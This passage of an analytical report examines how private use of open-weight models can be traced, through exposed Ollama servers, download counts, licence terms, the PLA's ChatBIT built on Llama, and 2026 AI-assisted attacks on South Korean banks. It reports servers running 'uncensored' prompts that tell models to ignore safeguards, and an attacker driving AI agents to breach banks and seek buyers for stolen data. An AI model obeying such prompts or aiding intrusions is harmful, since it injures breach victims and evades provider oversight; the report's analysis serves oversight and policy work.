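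Further training obscures a model's origin by changing its weights. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, obscures it without copying any weights. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes how quickly a model's origin becomes unclear. A team might use a GPT model to produce examples for training a small model that converts PDF files to clean text. The team then uses the small model to turn many documents into training data, and trains a new model on that data from scratch. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT, and the answer isn't obvious.

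Lambert gives examples of American models distilled from Chinese ones and the reverse. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Reuters's story on the disclosure plan names Nemotron among the American alternatives. The Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build at the research institute Ai2, learned from a mixture of open and closed models. China's government has made use of this overlap. In July its commerce ministry said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports.

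The chairs add to the difficulty with their third finding, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers extracted from American models, sometimes through fraudulent accounts. If a model takes on the nationality of the models whose outputs it learned from, then some Chinese models are partly American and Nemotron is partly Chinese. The chairs could reply that they care about who controls a developer and shapes its training, wherever the developer learned its methods. That position is coherent, but it requires a rule about the developer and the weights, which would not cover distillation.

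If officials defined a Chinese model by the share of its training compute that came from a Chinese developer, a company could escape the duty by training for longer. Cursor says Moonshot's base made up about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and 15% of that behind Composer 2.5. If the rule required a share of at least a fifth, Composer 2 would count as Chinese and Composer 2.5 would not, although both began as Kimi K2.5.

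The most workable test is whether a model's weights began as those of a Chinese developer's model. The answer is yes or no, and a company that modified a model knows which one it started with. The test would cover Airbnb, Thomson Reuters and both versions of Composer. It would exclude distillation, which few companies could trace anyway. It fails if someone who modified the model earlier hid which model they started with.

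Lambert wrote his article before the disclosure plan became public, and he mainly feared a hasty policy that would in effect ban Chinese open models in the United States. He also warned of requirements too burdensome for small open-source contributors to meet. A duty to trace every model that had influenced one's own would be a good example. Naming the immediate base model is much easier, and a rule could require it regardless of the model's country of origin. Buyers would learn more from such a rule, and officials would not need to define "Chinese". But it would do less to shame the users of Chinese models, which the administration reportedly wanted to do.

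### What questions to a company can find

The inquiry obtained details that only the companies had. An outside researcher testing Airbnb's assistant might have recognised that it ran on Qwen, but could not have learned how many support calls another model summarised or how long DoorDash would need to rebuild a system. There is some reason to trust the companies' answers, because a knowingly false statement to a congressional investigation can be a federal crime and staff could compare the answers with the internal records the companies handed over.

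The chairs first had to know whom to ask for this information. Airbnb had talked publicly about using Qwen, and a stranger had found Kimi's name in Cursor's software. Reuters reports that a DoorDash co-founder has said the company sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. The chairs would have had no reason to write to a business that had never mentioned its model and whose customers never came into contact with it. Nor could the committees question every company, since seven months of work covered only three.

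The three firms also had little to lose by answering. Their use was lawful, and they had technical and legal staff to handle the requests and reputations in Washington to protect. A criminal group would not reply, and a company abroad might not have to. Even a willing company can report only the models it knows about, which excludes any hidden in a supplier's product.

A general duty to post notices would remove the need to choose targets, because every company would have to disclose without being asked. But under a policy of naming and shaming, a company could avoid criticism by posting nothing. To deter this, the government would need a way to detect companies that hadn't posted, either by inspecting their systems or by recognising their models from outside.

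## Scans of exposed servers and counts of downloads

Outsiders can find some privately run models without a company's cooperation because their operators have left them open to the internet. In January 2026 the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that maps the internet, published a count of exposed servers running Ollama, a free program for self-hosting models. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* puts the number at 175,108 in 130 countries. To estimate how widely people use open models, analysts also look at download counts, records of which model descends from which, and figures quoted from investors.

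### How a scan recognises a server

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. A user can change one setting to reach it from elsewhere, but without a password or firewall, any computer on the internet can then reach it too.

A scanner sends a short request to each internet address in turn and stores the reply. Ollama replies with a fixed phrase saying that it is running, and the scanner can then request the list of installed models. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a measurement study, counts a server only if there is evidence of both the program and a model, because an open port (a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections) may belong to something else. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of the servers on ports other than Ollama's usual one, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.

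A scanner can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet address system, but the newer IPv6 has far too many for that. The IPv6 study looked only at devices such as home gateways, which rarely run language models, and confirmed one exposed Ollama server. It warns against concluding that exposure elsewhere on IPv6 is negligible.

### What 293 days of scanning found

The joint study recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, most of them in 2025. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), with the United States and Germany next. Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether measured by hosts, observations or days. Many operators kept several models; 40,694 hosts had both Llama and Qwen2.

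A model's family name may not show how it was later modified. When Censys sent test questions to exposed servers in September 2025, the largest group of near-identical answers, 9% of the total, named DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek is not among the top three families in the later study, probably because it built small versions of R1 on Qwen and Llama, and a scan that sorts by family may count them as Qwen or Llama models. The answers are also unreliable. One server returned a prompt describing its model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, although OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights.

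More than 48% of hosts in the joint study advertised tool use, the ability to call other software, such as a database. SentinelOne concludes that these systems are set up to act as well as to write. That may overstate the finding, because the scan was based on descriptions of what the installed models supported, and a model can support tools even if its operator has connected none.

The study identified at least 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of all hosts, and a minimum, because the researchers could read a prompt only where the server disclosed it. The count would also miss models whose weights had been fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, since they would need no such prompt. The study gives no overall share of servers that lack safety instructions. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade described the uses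 of this computing capacity as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal" in a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). The scan does not show how much of the use falls into each category, because it recorded what servers offered and not what people asked of them.

The researchers also could not identify most of the operators. They could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Even a clear result usually identifies an internet provider or cloud company rather than its customer. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), an independent researcher's account of a later scan, points out that a Llama server at the German hosting company Hetzner could be a student's project or a regulated firm's system for processing customer data. The two look the same from outside. Because strangers can send requests to an open server, its operator may not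 know who is using it.

### Why the counts differ so much

That later scan, in April 2026, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found more than 25,000 Ollama hosts. Researchers at Cisco Talos had run the same query in September 2025 and found 1,139. The author accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain a 22-fold rise.

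Differences between the searches may account for most of the apparent increase in exposed servers. Censys counted 21,100 hosts in a single day in the same month as the Cisco Talos search. If the Censys count was more complete than the Cisco Talos count, the number of exposed servers grew by less than a fifth by April. This comparison is rough because the two companies use different methods, but it makes a huge increase in private use look unlikely.

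| Source | Period | Hosts | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, cited in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | September 2025 | 1,139 | Results of a Shodan search |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100 | Every host that looked like Ollama |
| Censys, filtered | The same day | About 10,600 | The same, without suspected decoys |
| SentinelOne | 293 days, mostly 2025 | 175,108 | Every host found at least once |
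| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | The same Shodan search, repeated |

The figure of 175,108 hosts is a cumulative total over 293 days, not the number online at once. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced three-quarters of the observations. The study made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host roughly once a day, that average is in line with the two larger one-off counts. A cumulative total can also count one machine several times if its internet provider keeps changing its address. In May 2026, *Bleeding Llama*, by the security company Cyera, put the number of internet-facing Ollama servers at about 300,000. That number fits the other figures better as a cumulative total than as a count for one day.

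Scans can also count honeypots, which are fake servers that security firms set up to attract and study attackers. Censys noticed that more than half of its hosts were on one Amazon network, and that over 70% of the hosts there appeared to be running 49 or more services at once, which few real machines do. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services halved the count. Of the remaining 10,600 hosts, about 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. The joint study describes no similar filter.

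### From exposed servers to all servers

Most people who run Ollama never expose it, so a scan finds only the exceptions. The total number of installations is the number of exposed ones divided by the share that are exposed, and nobody has measured that share. Suppose a scan finds 20,000 genuine servers on a given day:

| Share of installations assumed to be exposed | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 |
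| 2% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.2% | 10,000,000 |

All three totals fit the scan equally well. Growth is just as hard to infer, because if private use doubled while better default settings halved the exposed share, the scan would find 20,000 servers again.

The exposed servers also differ from the rest. In the middle row, companies might run 800,000 of the million installations and hobbyists 200,000. If 0.5% of company servers and 8% of hobbyist servers are exposed, the scan finds 4,000 company servers and 16,000 hobbyist ones. Hobbyists then make up 80% of the sample but only 20% of the users. These shares are invented, but a bank with a security team is surely less likely to leave a server open than someone following an online tutorial, and a regulator would be more interested in the bank.

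Model sizes support the same conclusion. In the Censys data, about three-quarters of running models took up less than 5 gigabytes, and about 1% took up more than 50. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.5 needs far more than 50 gigabytes. Companies that run such models generally use software other than Ollama, so a search for Ollama would not find those models.

The scans give a rough lower bound on private use, since decoys and changing addresses inflate the count. They show that tens of thousands of machines run open models outside any developer's service, and that these machines depend heavily on a few model families. SentinelOne warns that a flaw in one popular model or file format could affect a large part of them at once, and in many cases no one would know whom to notify.

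### What a download count records

The download counts that the House committees resorted to are counts of requests for files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, its servers count requests for one or more designated files in each repository, by default a small configuration file. Every such request counts as a download, even if it asks only for information about the file and transfers none of it.

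Software that checks whether its copy of a model is up to date can add to the download count without downloading anything. A company whose automated tests load a model from Hugging Face 200 times a day adds about 6,000 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads the same model once and copies it to 500 of its own machines adds one. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that, for datasets, all files fetched from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download. This removes some of the repetition, but the rule for models has no such window.

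The models at the top of the rankings suggest that automated use strongly affects download counts. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the most downloaded model on the site was a detector of sexually explicit images. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the most downloaded model in late 2025 was a video-captioning model from ByteDance, fine-tuned from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Few people would choose either as an assistant, but companies build such models into systems that process images or video, and the software may download the model again each time a new machine starts. The rankings therefore don't show which models have the most users.

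The counter misses other downloads. A program that fetches the weights but not the configuration file does not add to the count, which is one explanation offered in a forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero*. Ollama has its own model registry, so many of the servers in the scans may have got their models without using Hugging Face. The count also excludes copies passed between colleagues or shared over BitTorrent. A single download can serve a very large number of people, as when Fireworks ran Kimi K2.5 for Cursor's customers.

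Even published totals can change later. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported that all-time counts had fallen. One person replied that a fall should be treated as a revision, since nobody can undo a download, but that only Hugging Face could say what had caused it.

Download counts are still useful for some comparisons. If similar models get similar amounts of automated traffic, a lasting change in their relative positions probably reflects a real change in popularity. Luong cites a project that found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total Hugging Face downloads in August 2025, and a separate popularity ranking from the same year, based on users' preferences, agrees. But neither source shows how many users the models have, let alone how many of them are American companies.

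### Family trees and missing parents

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can label it with the base model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these labels to build family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. Their example is Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned. The others were quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory.

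Luong repeats a claim that Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on the site. Her own tally of derivatives for the most downloaded models includes quantized copies and merged models as well as fine-tuned ones. If the 100,000 was counted the same way, many of them may be the same model in a smaller file. The count shows that Qwen is popular, but not that 100,000 people have changed how it behaves.

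A tree built from labels has no branch for a model whose uploader left out the label. Such a model looks as if it had been trained from scratch, so no one can tell from the labels how many are missing. Written descriptions fill some of the gaps, but a third of the models had no model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. Laufer and colleagues also found that descriptions tend to get shorter from one generation to the next, and that licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the terms of the original. A derivative of a restricted model may therefore have a licence that doesn't indicate its origin.

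Researchers have tried to work around the missing labels. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had people look for a base model in the model card, the repository and any accompanying paper, which helps only if the developer named it in one of these. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) recovers missing details automatically from a model's configuration file. The file describes the model's structure, which can narrow the search. But two companies can train separate models with the same structure, and under the instructions in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a model is a derivative only if it reuses another model's weights.

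The alternative is to compare the models' weights. Testing each of 1.86 million models against just 100 popular base models would take 186 million comparisons. Casper and colleagues consider mapping a whole repository this way impractical with current methods, and note that existing techniques do not handle models made by merging several others. Comparing one suspect model with one suspected parent takes much less computation. Both approaches require access to the weights, which a company can keep private.

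### Where the 80% figure came from

Perhaps the best-known adoption figure is that 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models. Luong's version, which she attributes to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is that 80% of US startups use Chinese base models to develop derivatives for their business. She calls this a "rough estimate" and cites an article in The Economist of 21 August 2025.

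Martin Casado, the partner quoted in the article, said of entrepreneurs who pitch to his firm that there was "an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model". He was giving his impression rather than survey results, and the startups that seek money from Andreessen Horowitz are not a random sample of American startups. Casado also spoke of using a model, while in the later version the startups are making derivatives, which is a narrower activity.

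It isn't entirely clear whom he meant by "they". If he meant only startups that build on open models, and those were a quarter of all startups, then 20% of startups would be using Chinese models. An investor who hears pitches every week may well notice a real change before it appears in statistics. His remark is decent evidence that Chinese models had become a normal choice among young AI companies, but it can't support a percentage for the country.

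Spending data give a much lower number for a different group. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks its customers' spending on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp customers that spent anything on AI in July 2026 paid for a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms run open models, many of them Chinese. By comparison, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI.

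The 6.1% figure doesn't refute Casado's claim, because many of Ramp's customers are not AI startups. It is also a poor measure of private use, because it includes companies that rent access to American open models and, like other spending figures, leaves out companies that run a model themselves. Surveying a random sample of companies, with a minimum level of use specified in the question, would give a better estimate. DoorDash had to set such a minimum for its own count.

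## ChatBIT: a military use of Llama revealed by a research paper

Scans and download counts rarely show who is running an open model, but researchers sometimes reveal it themselves, because academic papers normally name the model they built on. In June 2024 a Chinese defence journal published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that six researchers had built on Meta's Llama. Two of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The paper seems to have drawn little attention abroad until 1 November, when Reuters described it in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Meta had released the base model 20 months earlier.

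### What the researchers built

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model intended to help with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence gathered from public material and is unrelated to open-source software. Existing models invented too many facts for this work. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Three authors were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The two military authors came from the academy's information research centre and its institute for defence technology innovation.

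Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2, as does a later commentary, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). But the paper's abstract identifies it as LLaMA-13B, and Reuters dates the model's release to February 2023, when the first Llama came out. The version matters because Meta released the first Llama for research and non-commercial use and set different terms for its successors.

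The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU and between 1.59 and 3.21 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Neither measures factual accuracy, so an answer that matches except for one wrong date would still score well. A model trained on military dialogues would also pick up the usual wording of such answers, which could raise its scores without making it more accurate. The scores are therefore weak support for the researchers' conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

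Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung (2024) applies that figure to Vicuna in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The figure comes from a 2023 claim about Vicuna's general performance and does not measure how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much. Her comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training. But a small set of dialogues is more likely to have taught the model military vocabulary than new abilities. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT was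 in use, but they wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions in future.

### Why Meta's policy could not stop it

Meta's acceptable-use policy forbids using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a statement carried by GZERO Media, Meta also dismissed the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American open model as irrelevant.

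The first Llama was outdated, since Meta had released Llama 3.2 that September, but anyone who can fine-tune it can fine-tune a later version. Other Chinese defence researchers were already using Llama 2. Cheung found papers in which staff of the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC used it in electronic warfare simulations, and staff of the arms maker Norinco used it to control simulated forces.

ChatBIT's developers had downloaded the weights, so Meta could not see their work as it happened or disable their copy after the Reuters story. Meta could in principle have sued, but a claim against a Chinese military institute would have been unlikely to change anything. Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers".

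### How a licence is supposed to bind later users

Copyright normally stops people from copying someone else's work, and a software licence allows it on certain conditions. An acceptable-use policy adds a list of forbidden uses. Meta makes its policy part of Llama's licence, so a forbidden use also breaches the licence. Licence terms like these are generally meant to carry over to derivatives, which is how Moonshot's attribution clause for Kimi could apply to Cursor's Composer 2.

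*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails. No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights, and it is doubtful that it does because the law requires a human author. A developer could rely on contract law instead, but would then have to show that the user agreed to the terms or at least knew about them. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

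Many developers also publish a usage policy that conflicts with their own licence. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that broadly permits use and modification for any purpose. Alibaba also has a separate usage policy on its website, but the models' Hugging Face pages don't mention it. A user who complies with Apache 2.0 can reasonably argue that the policy doesn't apply to them.

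To find out how common these problems are, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in the card or licence. Permissive open-source licences covered 61.4% of the models. About three-quarters had some safety information, but the researchers identified it by searching for keywords, which can show that a card mentions a risk but not that anyone tested for it. More popular models were no better documented than others.

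Chae and colleagues propose changing all three documents. A "safety card" would name the models and synthetic data used to develop a model and describe how it behaved in tests of realistic misuse. Developers would use a standard template for acceptable-use policies. A revised version of Apache 2.0 would attach the policy, cover outputs as well as weights, and state whether users may train other models on those outputs.

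These changes would help a company that wants to know what it may do with a model, and would give a developer a better case against one that broke the terms. They would not have helped with ChatBIT, because Llama's terms already combined a licence with a ban on military use but lacked a way to detect a breach. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers often can't monitor later use, and suggest relying more on warnings when models are downloaded, reports from other users, reputation, and removal of offending models from repositories. An army that keeps its model on its own servers can ignore all of these.

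### From Llama to DeepSeek

Researchers have since found many more military projects in patents and purchasing records. One involves Geng Guotong, a member of the ChatBIT team. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, lists a patent application that Geng and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science filed on 13 December 2024. They proposed fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, and named Llama among the possible models. Meta had called PLA use of Llama unauthorised six weeks earlier.

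DeepSeek was the name that appeared most often in 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to it in military and defence-industry purchasing records, though some were repeated references to the same document. The earliest dated from February, a month after DeepSeek released R1. In October, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, while only one mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of purchasing documents over six months for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny part of its purchasing.

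A model's name in a notice can also hide its origin. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory requested sixteen export-controlled Nvidia chips in May 2025 for research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek built its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 on Llama. If the laboratory meant that version, it wanted the chips for research with another derivative of Meta's model. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek models of this kind remain subject to the base model's licence, so Meta's ban on military use would apply again.

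A notice that names DeepSeek also doesn't show that the company was involved, because the PLA could have downloaded the weights without its help, just as ChatBIT's developers could use Llama without Meta's. DeepSeek may still have helped. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations.

### What each document proves

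The documents are evidence of different stages, from an idea to a system in daily use.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | An organisation designed a system and wanted rights to the design | Whether anyone built it, and with which of the models named |
| Research paper | Researchers built something and tested it | Whether anyone used it outside the laboratory |
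| Request for proposals | A military unit wanted to buy something | Whether a supplier delivered it |
| Contract award | The unit chose a supplier | Whether the product worked or stayed in use |
| Supplier's statement | A company says it delivered a product | Whether the statement is accurate |

Requests are the most plentiful kind of evidence. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger collection, then read many of the relevant ones themselves. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were often experimenting. The researchers could not tell which projects had produced anything the PLA adopted.

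Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* used 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, or about one for every three requests. This ratio is a reason not to count each request as a purchase, but it doesn't measure the share of requests that led to awards, because one project can generate several requests and the PLA may not publish every award.

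The House report on Chinese models also relied on requests. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees cited an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, a January 2026 request for servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen, and a July notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility. The committees did not identify a live military operation that had used DeepSeek.

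Evidence of deployment comes mostly from people with something to promote. The Chinese software company TRS, which built its own model on a DeepSeek model, reported in its 2024 annual report that customers for its intelligence model included several defence departments and two PLA universities. Haver treats this as a sign that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Norinco displayed a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that a senior engineer at an AVIC aircraft design institute said his team was using DeepSeek for research, which is fairly good evidence of use in aircraft research but not in combat.

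### Organisations that leave no papers or tenders

ChatBIT became public because its developers wanted to publish. Four of the six worked at universities, where researchers build careers on papers, and the project had a grant from a Beijing science foundation. A secret weapons programme would have no such reason to describe its model. Purchasing records have a similar bias. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA published its requests to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Their collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. A unit with its own engineers and spare servers could download DeepSeek without buying anything, and would not appear in the records.

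Part of the apparent move from Llama to DeepSeek may also be a change in which models people were willing to name. Chinese officials promote DeepSeek as a way to depend less on Western technology, so a supplier has good reason to mention it in a bid. Naming Llama became more awkward after Reuters wrote about ChatBIT. Geng's patent application is evidence against an immediate change, and DeepSeek's technical appeal is probably the larger cause, but the documents alone aren't enough to separate the two.

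Published documents can reveal misuse of hosted models as well. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (July 2026) reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and reported that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the outputs came directly from the companies' own services, OpenAI and Anthropic could at least search their records for the accounts involved.

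Outsiders may not be able to consult the same evidence for long. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual requests because the material is sensitive, so readers have to ask them for the sources. Relying on published requests also makes it risky to compare countries, since an army that publishes thousands of tenders will seem to use open models more than one that publishes none.

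## The 2026 attacks on South Korean financial firms

Criminals have no reason to publish papers or tenders, but the machines they use can hold a record of their AI models. In October 2026 the US security company CrowdStrike found such a record after a series of attacks on South Korean banks and other financial firms. The record listed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. But the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller, so this is a doubtful example of private use.

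### From seven firms to sixteen

The attacks came to light on 30 September, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). By 5 October, seven firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Yegaram Savings Bank, with about 40,000 people, and Shinhan Bank, with about 25,000, accounted for nearly all of those affected. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

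On 14 October the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, raised the count to 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records. The number of firms had more than doubled, and the number of people had risen by about half if each record belongs to one person. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists online investment firms and cryptocurrency businesses among the 16. The records contained names, contact details and national registration numbers. The regulator had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

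Other counts from those weeks differ because they include failed attempts. Reuters counted at least nine targeted banks. Two large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attempts but confirmed no leaks. Even the highest figures are small by recent Korean standards. A 2025 breach at the online retailer Coupang affected 33 million people.

### How suspicion fell on AI

The speed of the attacks was one reason to suspect that AI was used. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said in Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that the attacks had taken days, while human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. His argument is suggestive at best, since a large team with ordinary automated tools can also attack many firms at once.

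Investigators also had a more specific clue in the title of a web page on one of the servers used in the attacks. It contained Chinese text associated with a program called ARTEX, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had published it earlier in 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a notice against using it on live systems. ARTEX connects to outside language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and is not one itself, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

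In the first week, officials could name a tool but not an AI model. On 6 October President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI use in some of the attacks, and police opened a formal investigation with a team of 28. Three days later the team had grown to 43, as Jhoo reported in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (2026).

Police had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks by 8 October, but most served to hide the attacker's real traces, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers remain unidentified in 16 of the 18 suspected overseas attacks that Korean financial companies have reported since 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

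### What the attacker's servers held

CrowdStrike learned much more because the attacker had left folders on two servers open to anyone on the internet. It published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike's researchers traced the attacks to one internet address, where they found a running copy of ARTEX and a document of instructions in Chinese. The document mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong. The server there held ARTEX's configuration files and histories of the attacker's sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with AI.

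These files show which models the attacker used. ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, and for some of the Claude Code sessions the attacker used GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (Z.AI), and Grok 4.6, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI offers as a hosted service.

This makes it hard to tell how much the attacker used Claude itself. Several news reports state that the attacker "asked Claude" where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but Bot Mutiny points out that CrowdStrike's wording does not make clear which model powered the other sessions. Anthropic received those prompts if the model was Claude, but they probably went somewhere else if it was GLM-5.3. Anthropic did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

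The files also show only which model the attacker's software requested, and a dishonest reseller could have supplied a cheaper model under DeepSeek's name. The identifier that exposed Cursor's Composer 2 has the same weakness.

CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, because the prompts were in Chinese and ARTEX came from China, and it thought the motive was money. The choice of tool is weak evidence. Lim warned against blaming China because of it, since anyone can download a Chinese tool or model.

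In one session, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher living in Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike could not firmly link these details to the attacker, and that the Korean authorities had not identified anyone. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

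Police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. A week after CrowdStrike's report, the regulator was still investigating whether the same group had attacked all 16 firms. If several groups were involved, the findings about DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 may apply to only some of the breaches.

### Where the open models were running

The attacks count as private use only if no provider could see what the attacker was doing with the models. Most accounts name the models without saying where they ran. The exception is a statement from CrowdStrike, quoted by the security news site BleepingComputer and repeated by Bot Mutiny, that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via" a service that was itself "likely" a reseller. None of these accounts explains how the attacker accessed GLM-5.3. The attacker could have run a self-hosted copy, but there is no evidence of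 one.

A reseller sends its customers' requests to a model and charges for the answers. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, this reseller could have sent the attacker's requests either to DeepSeek's own service or to a copy of the model running elsewhere. DeepSeek would have received the requests only if the reseller used its service, and they would then have arrived under the reseller's account. Either way, the requests passed through the reseller, which could have refused to serve the attacker.

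Intermediaries that pass requests on to AI models also create a gap in oversight, but it affects closed models as much as open ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, describes a grey market of these intermediaries, known as "transfer stations". The report is about Chinese developers copying American models, but it notes that the intermediaries make requests harder to trace. A developer that finds an attack in its logs may be able to identify only the company that passed it on.

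### When a provider notices first

A year earlier, Anthropic had discovered an attack from its own records. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity on its service and concluded that a group backed by the Chinese government was using Claude to break into organisations around the world. In an account published in November, Anthropic said it spent about ten days investigating the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Smith (2025) reports the company's statement that it had thwarted the first documented large attack run mostly by AI. "Thwarted" overstates the result, because Asia Business Daily's *Security Breached in the Race to Boost Productivity with AI* reports that the group had targeted more than 30 companies and government agencies and had succeeded in some cases.

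| | South Korean firms, 2026 | Attacks using Claude, 2025 |
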